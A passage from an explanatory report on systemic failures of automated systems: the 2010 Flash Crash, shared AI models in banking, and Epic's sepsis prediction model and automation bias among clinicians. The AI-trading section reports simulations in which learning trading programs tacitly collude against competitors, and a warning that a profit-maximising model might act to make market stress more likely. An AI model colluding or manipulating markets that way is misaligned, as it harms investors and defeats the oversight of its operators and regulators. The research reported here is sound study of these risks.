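If every buyer keeps the contract, *k* is 1 and volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09), only about 10% above *B*, so the program's own sales add little. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*, and the program sells 1.8 times as fast. Above about eleven times, 0.09 × *k* exceeds 1 and volume grows every minute without limit. In reality *k* varied from second to second and the order was finite, but the model shows that the danger came from combining the selling rule with rapid resale by other firms. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*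 (Kyle, 2014) made this link between hot-potato volume and the speed of the program.

Neither side knew the other's rule. The fund manager's staff could in principle have stopped their program during the thirteen minutes before the halt, but their screen showed a falling price on a day full of bad news about European government debt, without showing how much of the volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

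### Shares that sold for a cent

The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it costs more. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares or funds that track the same index. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together, and on 6 May it spread the selling pressure to shares within moments.

Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. This human oversight was sensible for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, buy orders for individual shares disappeared. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices that some firms posted only to meet a requirement to quote a price at all times. A few shares of large companies such as Accenture traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

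Between 14:40 and 15:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary savers who had left stop orders with their brokers. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* recounts that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. They chose the 60% threshold only after the event, so a trader considering buying at a 50% discount that afternoon could not know whether the trade would stand. Someone who bought at such a price and sold elsewhere risked having only one of the two trades cancelled. This uncertainty gave firms another reason to stay out of the market.

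### What the audit trail showed

Kirilenko and his co-authors used a confidential CFTC record of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The exchange did not label any of them as high-frequency traders, so the economists sorted them by behaviour. They looked for accounts that traded often on the first three days but kept their holdings very small relative to their volume, both during the day and at the end of it. They classed the sixteen busiest as "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as "Market Makers". Because they used only the first three days, an account's behaviour in the crash could not change its group.

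On those earlier days the sixteen accounts made up about a third of all trading. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the intermediaries could absorb only a small part of that. Arbitrageurs and similar traders took up most of the difference, probably while selling shares.

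Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the second-by-second link between price changes and changes in each group's holdings was different during the crash. It was different for the Market Makers, but the economists found no significant change for the high-frequency group as prices fell. They also examined the last 100 contracts to trade at each price before the price dropped. High-frequency accounts made 55% of the aggressive sales (sales that fill an order already waiting) among these contracts, compared with 34% overall. This pattern fits fast programs selling to slower traders who have not yet updated their prices, and it appeared on ordinary days as well as on 6 May.

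*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash, but that their response to the selling made it worse. This is compatible with the later finding, even though that finding can seem to clear them of blame. A firm that always sells quickly after buying does little harm when other buyers are present, but adds to the fall when they are missing. The market as a whole failed even though each part of it behaved as designed.

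### The dispute over the cause

According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the joint report blamed the futures algorithm and criticised high-frequency traders for withdrawing as prices fell. CME objected in a public statement the day after the report appeared, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the seller had traded more than half of them while prices were rising again. The joint report's own figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading halted.

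In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blamed the crash on one badly timed trade by someone who did not know how little the market could absorb, rather than on a flaw in the market, as others had. He added that it could have happened to anyone. This remark somewhat undermines his case, because a market that any ordinary investor can bring down by mistake has a systemic problem. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), he described nervous markets, disappearing buyers, a large automated sale, and arbitrage that spread the disruption within minutes.

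In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that for more than two hours on 6 May his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times and cancelled them without selling anything. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

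The American authorities claimed that Sarao contributed to the crash, not that he caused it. He had switched off his program at about 14:40, minutes before the lowest point, and he admitted to spoofing on many other days when no crash followed. Every other suspect had also behaved similarly without a crash. The large seller had sold as many contracts in a day within the previous twelve months, though by a slower method, and the high-frequency traders had traded in much the same way all week. A combination of causes is therefore more plausible than any single one, although how much each contributed remains uncertain.

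Attribution took so long partly because the audit trail that Kirilenko and colleagues used listed only completed trades. It omitted cancelled orders, which make up almost all of spoofing. Recordings of the full order book existed, but investigators in 2010 were mainly asking who had sold. An anonymous trader who had spent a long time studying order-book data reportedly drew the authorities' attention to Sarao. Share trading was harder to reconstruct because it took place on many competing exchanges and private venues, each with its own records and clocks. Regulators took almost five months to reconstruct half an hour of trading.

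### New rules and what they make visible

The United States already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price move, but they were not triggered on 6 May. They required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and after 14:30 a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. In testimony that month, the SEC said it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The first version halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Other rules followed over the next decade.

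| Rule | What it requires | What it makes visible, and to whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit Up-Limit Down (from 2013, replacing the first single-share pauses) | Exchanges block trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds | An abnormal price, to all traders at once |
| Revised market-wide circuit breakers (from 2013) | All share trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%; at 20% it stops for the day | A fall across the whole market, to all traders |
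| Market Access Rule (2010) | Brokers must check orders against limits before sending them to an exchange | A client's unusually large or faulty order, to its broker |
| Regulation SCI, for "systems compliance and integrity" (2014) | Exchanges, clearing houses and some other venues must test their systems and report serious faults | Faults in the market's own computers, to the SEC and affected members |
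| Consolidated Audit Trail (rule in 2012, reporting from 2020) | Exchanges and brokers must record every order for shares and options, including changes and cancellations | The full history of an order across venues, to regulators, by the next day |

The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes in 2010, and that July Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing in futures markets. Futures exchanges extended their own safeguards. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes "velocity logic", which pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast, whatever type of order caused the move.

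None of these rules would reveal to other traders that an investor has 75,000 contracts to sell. Regulators have a reason to keep that hidden, because if other firms knew, they would sell first and the investor would get a worse price. This opacity protects pension funds and savers, but it also adds to the risk. The rules therefore make the effects visible quickly but reveal the causes later and only to officials.

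The safeguards adopted after the 2010 crash have gaps. The Consolidated Audit Trail does not cover futures, so it would not contain the orders that started the crash. Regulation SCI applies to the computers that run the market but not to most trading firms' algorithms. Circuit breakers can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in China, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs could not bring a fund's price back into line with the shares it held while some of those shares were not trading, and several funds fell much further than their holdings. The market-wide breakers were more clearly successful in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when they stopped trading four times and it resumed in an orderly way each time.

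### Monoculture

The trading programs of 2010 followed different rules, and the danger came from how those rules interacted. Machine learning has added the worry that many firms will rely on the same model and make the same mistake. A later section covers bank outages in 2026, and the next one covers a single supplier's model in many American hospitals.

Sharing a model can do harm even without a crash or a breakdown. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that choose from the same pool of job applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of other firms' errors, or with an algorithm that all firms share. They proved that all the firms can end up with worse hires than if none had adopted the algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any firm's own evaluators and adopting it is each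 firm's best choice whatever the others do.

For example, two banks each want to hire one of three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever bank hires them. A coin toss decides which bank picks first. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking by a bank's own recruiters half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. It ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the recruiters. The table gives the average value of the first bank's hire.

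| | Other bank uses its own recruiters | Other bank uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This bank uses its own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This bank uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

In both columns the bank does better with the algorithm, so both banks adopt it and each gets 6.18 on average. Each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. The loss arises when the algorithm wrongly ranks the middling applicant first. The bank that picks first hires that person, and the other bank then relies on the same faulty ranking. The second bank finds the best applicant only 68% of the time, whereas recruiters assessing the applicants afresh would do so 76% of the time.

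The loss here is less than half a percent, and it would vanish if the algorithm put the best applicant first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result establishes that such a loss is possible, but not how large it is in any real market. The result also concerns the average quality of decisions, while how often everyone fails on the same day is more important for financial stability.

Suppose ten banks each use a model to judge risk, and each model fails on 1% of days. The models might fail independently, or all ten banks might use the same model.

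| On a given day | Ten independent models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of banks whose model fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two fail | 0.43% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Whether ten banks use separate, equally reliable models or share one, each bank faces the same risk that its model will fail, so a bank that looks only at its own record has no reason to object to sharing. It may even prefer the shared model, since there are fewer occasions when any bank's model fails. But when only one bank's model fails and that bank has to sell assets quickly, the other nine can buy. When the shared model fails, all ten banks try to sell, and the market may run out of buyers, as the E-mini market did.

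A more accurate shared model that fails on 0.5% of days instead of 1% would halve the average number of failures, but all ten banks would still fail together about once in 200 days. It is also unrealistic to expect separate models to fail fully independently. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a data feed that all ten banks use, the banks will fail together at least once in 1,000 days, however different the models are otherwise. A supervisor assessing the diversity of a group of models would therefore need to look at their data as well as their makers.

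### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the European Union's financial system as a whole. In December its scientific advisers published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), which describes how AI could amplify five familiar sources of systemic risk: promises to pay out cash faster than assets can be sold, exposure to the same shock, links between institutions, dependence on services with few substitutes, and debt that makes booms and busts larger.

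The advisers put difficulty of monitoring at the top of their list of AI's risky features because it affects all five sources. Developers may not be able to predict what their own systems will do, users may not be able to tell whether an AI agent is doing what they intended, and supervisors may be unable to check either. Supplier concentration and model uniformity each affect four of the five. AI's speed could make a flash crash spread beyond high-frequency traders, although the advisers acknowledge that such crashes have so far reversed quickly and done limited damage. Models also learn from the past, so a model trained on data with few crises may underestimate the chance of one, and banks that use similar data will make the same error at the same time.

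Cecchetti and colleagues point out that their ranking counts how many kinds of risk each feature affects, not how strong the effects are. A feature with only two links could be the most dangerous. They also had little recent evidence on how banks use AI. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most were neither using AI nor planning to soon for most purposes, and very few used language models. Later data showed banks using AI mainly for customer support, fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks, and sorting clients into groups.

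The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Three-quarters used AI. A third of the uses relied on a system from an outside supplier, up from 17% two years earlier. When firms named their suppliers, the top three accounted for 73% of those named for cloud services and 44% of those named for models. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

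In the same survey, about four-fifths of the firms that used AI applied some explainability method to show why a model gave a certain answer, typically by estimating how much each input contributed to the result. Yet only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partially understood it, often because an outside company had built the model. In Burrell's terms, both the supplier's secrecy and the model's complexity may limit understanding, and explainability methods help only with complexity.

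In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that models used in trading might lead firms to take similar positions and then sell at the same time. A model trained to maximise profit might also learn that it earns more in periods of stress, and act in ways that make such periods more likely, without anyone intending it.

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities for the G20 countries, identified dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. A year later it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use, with no agreed definitions and little comparable data. In June 2026 it proposed twelve "sound practices" for firms, which cover governance and each stage of a system's life (FSB, 2026). They also cover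 explainability, human oversight and AI agents, according to XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the resulting framework in October. That month the FSB's chair listed AI, government bonds and private credit among current risks, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026).

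The practices are guidance for individual firms, and the ten-bank example suggests a limit to what they can achieve. Even if every bank governed its model well, all ten could still be using the same one. Only a body that can compare firms can detect that, and the European advisers note that most of the companies that make the models are outside the EU and beyond the reach of financial supervisors. They propose stronger circuit breakers, adjusted capital and liquidity requirements, labels on products that use AI, and rules that make suppliers and users bear part of the losses. Many of these measures would limit the damage from a shared error even if no one had found it yet.

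### Experiments with AI traders, and reasons for doubt

Since no known market crash has resulted from a shared AI model, researchers have used simulations. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let several programs learn to trade by trial and error in an artificial market. Although the programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their joint profits and made prices less informative. In some settings, each program learned that the others would retaliate if it traded more aggressively. In others, all the programs permanently stopped using aggressive strategies after a few bad results. The second outcome is a form of monoculture because it depends on the programs learning in the same flawed way.

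Language models behave differently because they start from written instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave them roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated share market. They generally kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Different instructions led to different trading, so there is a risk that firms using similar instructions and the same underlying model will react alike to the same news.

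There is also evidence that AI could reduce herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a well-known laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to buy or sell. People sometimes ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The models relied on their own hints more often than people had, which suggests that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. They did follow others when they were instructed to maximise profit and following was the rational choice.

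This experiment tests imitation, but traders can end up on the same side in other ways. Ten copies of one model can sell together without imitating each other because each makes the same error about the same news. The experiment's private hints differed by design, whereas in a real market most public information reaches everyone. All three studies also used simpler or older systems than firms could buy by late 2026, so the exact behaviour may not carry over.

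Another reason for doubt is that two banks that start with the same model may train it further on their own data, give it different goals and set different limits on its decisions. Some researchers cited by the European advisers expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do, although the advisers reply that this holds only if markets are otherwise perfect. The advisers accept that AI may help institutions identify and manage risks, including rare ones, by letting them examine many more scenarios. They also note that herding is older than AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and the four largest suppliers of risk-management systems already have more than half of that market. Whether AI adds to this uniformity or reduces it depends on how much the firms' models have in common, and few authorities yet collect the data needed to find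 out.

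## Sepsis prediction in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use a learned model from one company, Epic Systems, to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. American hospitals treat an estimated 1.7 million adults for sepsis each year (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses.

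The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside Epic's main product, the electronic health record software in which staff enter and look up patients' details. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. Every fifteen minutes, the model uses the data in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, a nurse or doctor receives an alert and decides what to do. The model is proprietary, and Epic shares the details of how it works with its customers but not with the public.

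### The first version

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the estimated probability of sepsis, each *x* is an item from the record, such as a laboratory result, and each *b* is a weight learned from past patients. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. An expert with the weights could calculate any score by hand. In Burrell's terms, the model was opaque to outsiders more because of secrecy than complexity.

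Epic told hospitals that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The best-known independent test came three years after the release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

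Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to different definitions of sepsis rather than to a miscalculation by Epic. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. A hospital that read only the headline figure could not tell how much it depended on the definition used.

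### How many alerts for each true case

At Michigan, the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published figures are enough to reconstruct the full result.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, or about one in eight. At these rates, staff on a ward with 1,000 admissions a year would assess 181 flagged patients to find 22 with sepsis, while another 44 patients would develop sepsis without an alert.

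Most of those 22 patients would have gained little from the alert, because their doctors were already treating them. In the study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one in every 38 flagged patients. On the imaginary ward, that would be about five a year.

These figures apply only if staff assess each patient once. Scores change every fifteen minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, and looked only for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

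The table also shows that a nurse could conclude little from the absence of an alert. Overall, 6.6% of patients had sepsis, compared with 12.1% of those with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. This was true at Michigan even when the software was running normally, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 could no longer rely on the absence of alarms because their alarm program had stalled.

Epic disputed the study. A spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A lower threshold does produce more false alarms, but the AUC covers all thresholds, so a different one would not have improved it, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction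 in deaths from sepsis.

A randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022 gives Epic's case better support. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, they assigned 598 emergency patients flagged by the first version of Epic's model to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists were shown the alert. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. An inaccurate model can evidently still be useful where a hospital has arranged for someone to act on its alerts, although this was a small trial at one hospital.

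### When the model followed the doctors

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order raised the score, and the model then seemed to have detected the disease.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how Kamran and colleagues at the university measured this effect. Over whole hospital stays, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood.

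The model's score depended partly on the tests and drugs that doctors had ordered, but this was hidden from them. A doctor who suspected sepsis might reasonably take a high score as independent confirmation, when her own orders had helped raise it.

Results also varied between hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, as Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three validations covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. The individual results differed so much that this average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

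### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The model uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. It is more accurate than the earlier version, but nobody could work out its scores by hand.

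The largest validation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, all of which had retrained the new model. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained model on 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's standard model, without retraining, at three other hospitals near Boston.

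| Version and place | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Patients flagged per true case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 8 |
| First version, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14 |
| Second version, retrained, the same four | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 4–8 |
| Second version, retrained, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 9 |
| Second version, not retrained, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 7 |

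The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems where researchers compared them directly. It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and his co-authors used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they excluded scores from after doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. But at their hospitals the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test, so the second version may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

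Most alerts are still false, and this is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a share *s* of patients with sepsis and a share *f* of other patients receive an alert, and a share *p* of all patients have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the 2026 study at Michigan, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Because only 4.1% of patients had sepsis, 13% of alerts were correct. For half of the alerts to be correct while the model still caught 60% of cases, the share of patients without sepsis who were flagged would have to fall from 17% to below 3%. Any early warning system for an uncommon condition has this difficulty.

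The number of false alerts again depends on how researchers count. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, but 24 when they examined successive scores and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC was 0.86 with the first method and 0.62 with the second. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to respond to an alert when it arrives, without knowing which score will be the patient's highest.

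Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, which Wong and colleagues recommend because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. In the analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later one that would have come just before sepsis began. The two studies measured different things, and only the Tufts hospitals used a model without retraining, so the results do not contradict each other. But a hospital that mutes alerts to avoid overloading staff should check which alerts it is losing.

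### One model in many hospitals

Each hospital sees only its own alerts. Staff can see false alarms when they respond to them, but a missed case does not appear in the alert log. To find missed cases, someone has to go back through patient records and compare every case of sepsis with the patient's earlier scores.

Even a hospital that does this may have too few cases to notice a problem. Suppose an update to the model lowers the share of cases it catches from 60% to 50%. At a hospital with ten cases a month, the model would catch an average of five instead of six, but chance alone often changes the monthly number by one or two. Across a hundred such hospitals, it would catch about 500 cases a month instead of 600, and chance would seldom move that total by more than about thirty. The decline would be obvious in the combined figures, but American hospitals have no routine system for pooling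 them.

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025, based on a 2023 survey, that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those got models from the supplier of their electronic health record system. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients.

Local testing matters because the same score means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even with no fault in the software. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a usable score.

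A change in patients can affect every hospital that uses the same model at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the rise was probably appropriate, since the remaining patients were sicker, but it came when staff had little time to respond.

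This is a common-mode risk, like the banks' shared model, but a missed case in Ohio does not cause one in Oregon. The harm is the sum of many separate failures, which makes it easier to overlook than a market crash or a blackout. Hospitals that share a model also lose an independent check. If one transfers a patient to another, a second low score adds little reassurance.

Faults also persist because each organisation decides when to upgrade. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic had released a replacement. The second version is somewhat less uniform because each hospital's model is retrained on different patients. But at Mass General Brigham, Epic still set the model's structure, inputs and training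 settings, so a mistake in any of these could reach every user.

### Can clinicians correct a wrong prediction?

Defenders of imperfect advisory models usually argue that a professional makes the final decision. Jabbour and colleagues tested this defence in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first assessed two patients without help and then six with an AI model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

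Half of the participants also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. If such explanations help people catch errors, a map that highlighted irrelevant areas should have helped these participants recognize the biased model.

Without help, the participants were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The improvement of about two points from adding explanations to the biased model was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of seven points. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

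Another study of explanations, by Prinster and colleagues in 2024, had similar results. In it, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. Some explanations marked a region of the image, and others compared the image with earlier examples. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with comparisons. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with marked regions and 26.1% with comparisons. Marking a region seems to have made the advice more persuasive without helping physicians recognise when it was wrong.

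Also in 2024, Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they noticed something odd. But they gave no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, and the time they spent looking at an explanation did not match how useful they said it was.

Training, a possible alternative to explanations, did not remove automation bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi et al., 2025). The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of these. That group's diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% in the other group, a gap of 14 points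 after statistical adjustment. GPT-4o is now old, but the errors were deliberate, so the result does not depend on how good the model was. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training reduced the bias.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 28 pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice from the AI overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases, while the pathologists' overall performance improved. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the pathologists already had their own estimates to defend, whereas Jabbour's participants saw the prediction together with the case. Asking clinicians to commit to a view first is therefore a plausible safeguard. Everett and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American clinicians and found no significant difference.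 Diagnostic scores averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with conventional resources. But they had not planted any errors, so the trial provides little evidence about protection against bad advice.

Researchers also disagree about time pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, and cites a 2004 conference paper. In Rosbach's small web experiment, pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it, they seemed to deviate further from the right answer. One such experiment does not overturn the FDA's view, which is also plausible on general grounds, but the evidence is thin for a rule that affects every sepsis alert.

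Unlike staff on a ward with a sepsis model, the participants in these experiments saw a prediction for every case and had a reason to consider each one. A nurse whose last seven alerts were false is more likely to dismiss the eighth, usually correctly. Staff on a real ward may therefore ignore a correct alert as well as follow a wrong one. The experiments also provide little evidence about patients the model never flags, who were the majority of sepsis cases in the 2021 study. They do show that a clinician's presence is not enough to correct a biased model, which is a problem for any law that relies on human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act.

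Alerts can still save lives. Arabi and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) ran a trial in which wards at five Saudi hospitals introduced electronic sepsis screening in a random order. Among about 60,000 patients, those on wards with screening were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, after adjustment. The alert followed a published rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, which staff could check in seconds. The trial was not designed to show whether this transparency contributed to the result.

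### Which tools the FDA regulates

Under an American law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's guidance, in the version of 29 January 2026, interprets them as follows:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from test instruments, or patterns such as continuous heart readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
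3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth criteria, and the guidance lists it as an example of a device. On the fourth, the agency reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review how the software reached its conclusion. For the same reason, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from familiar measurements, but does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

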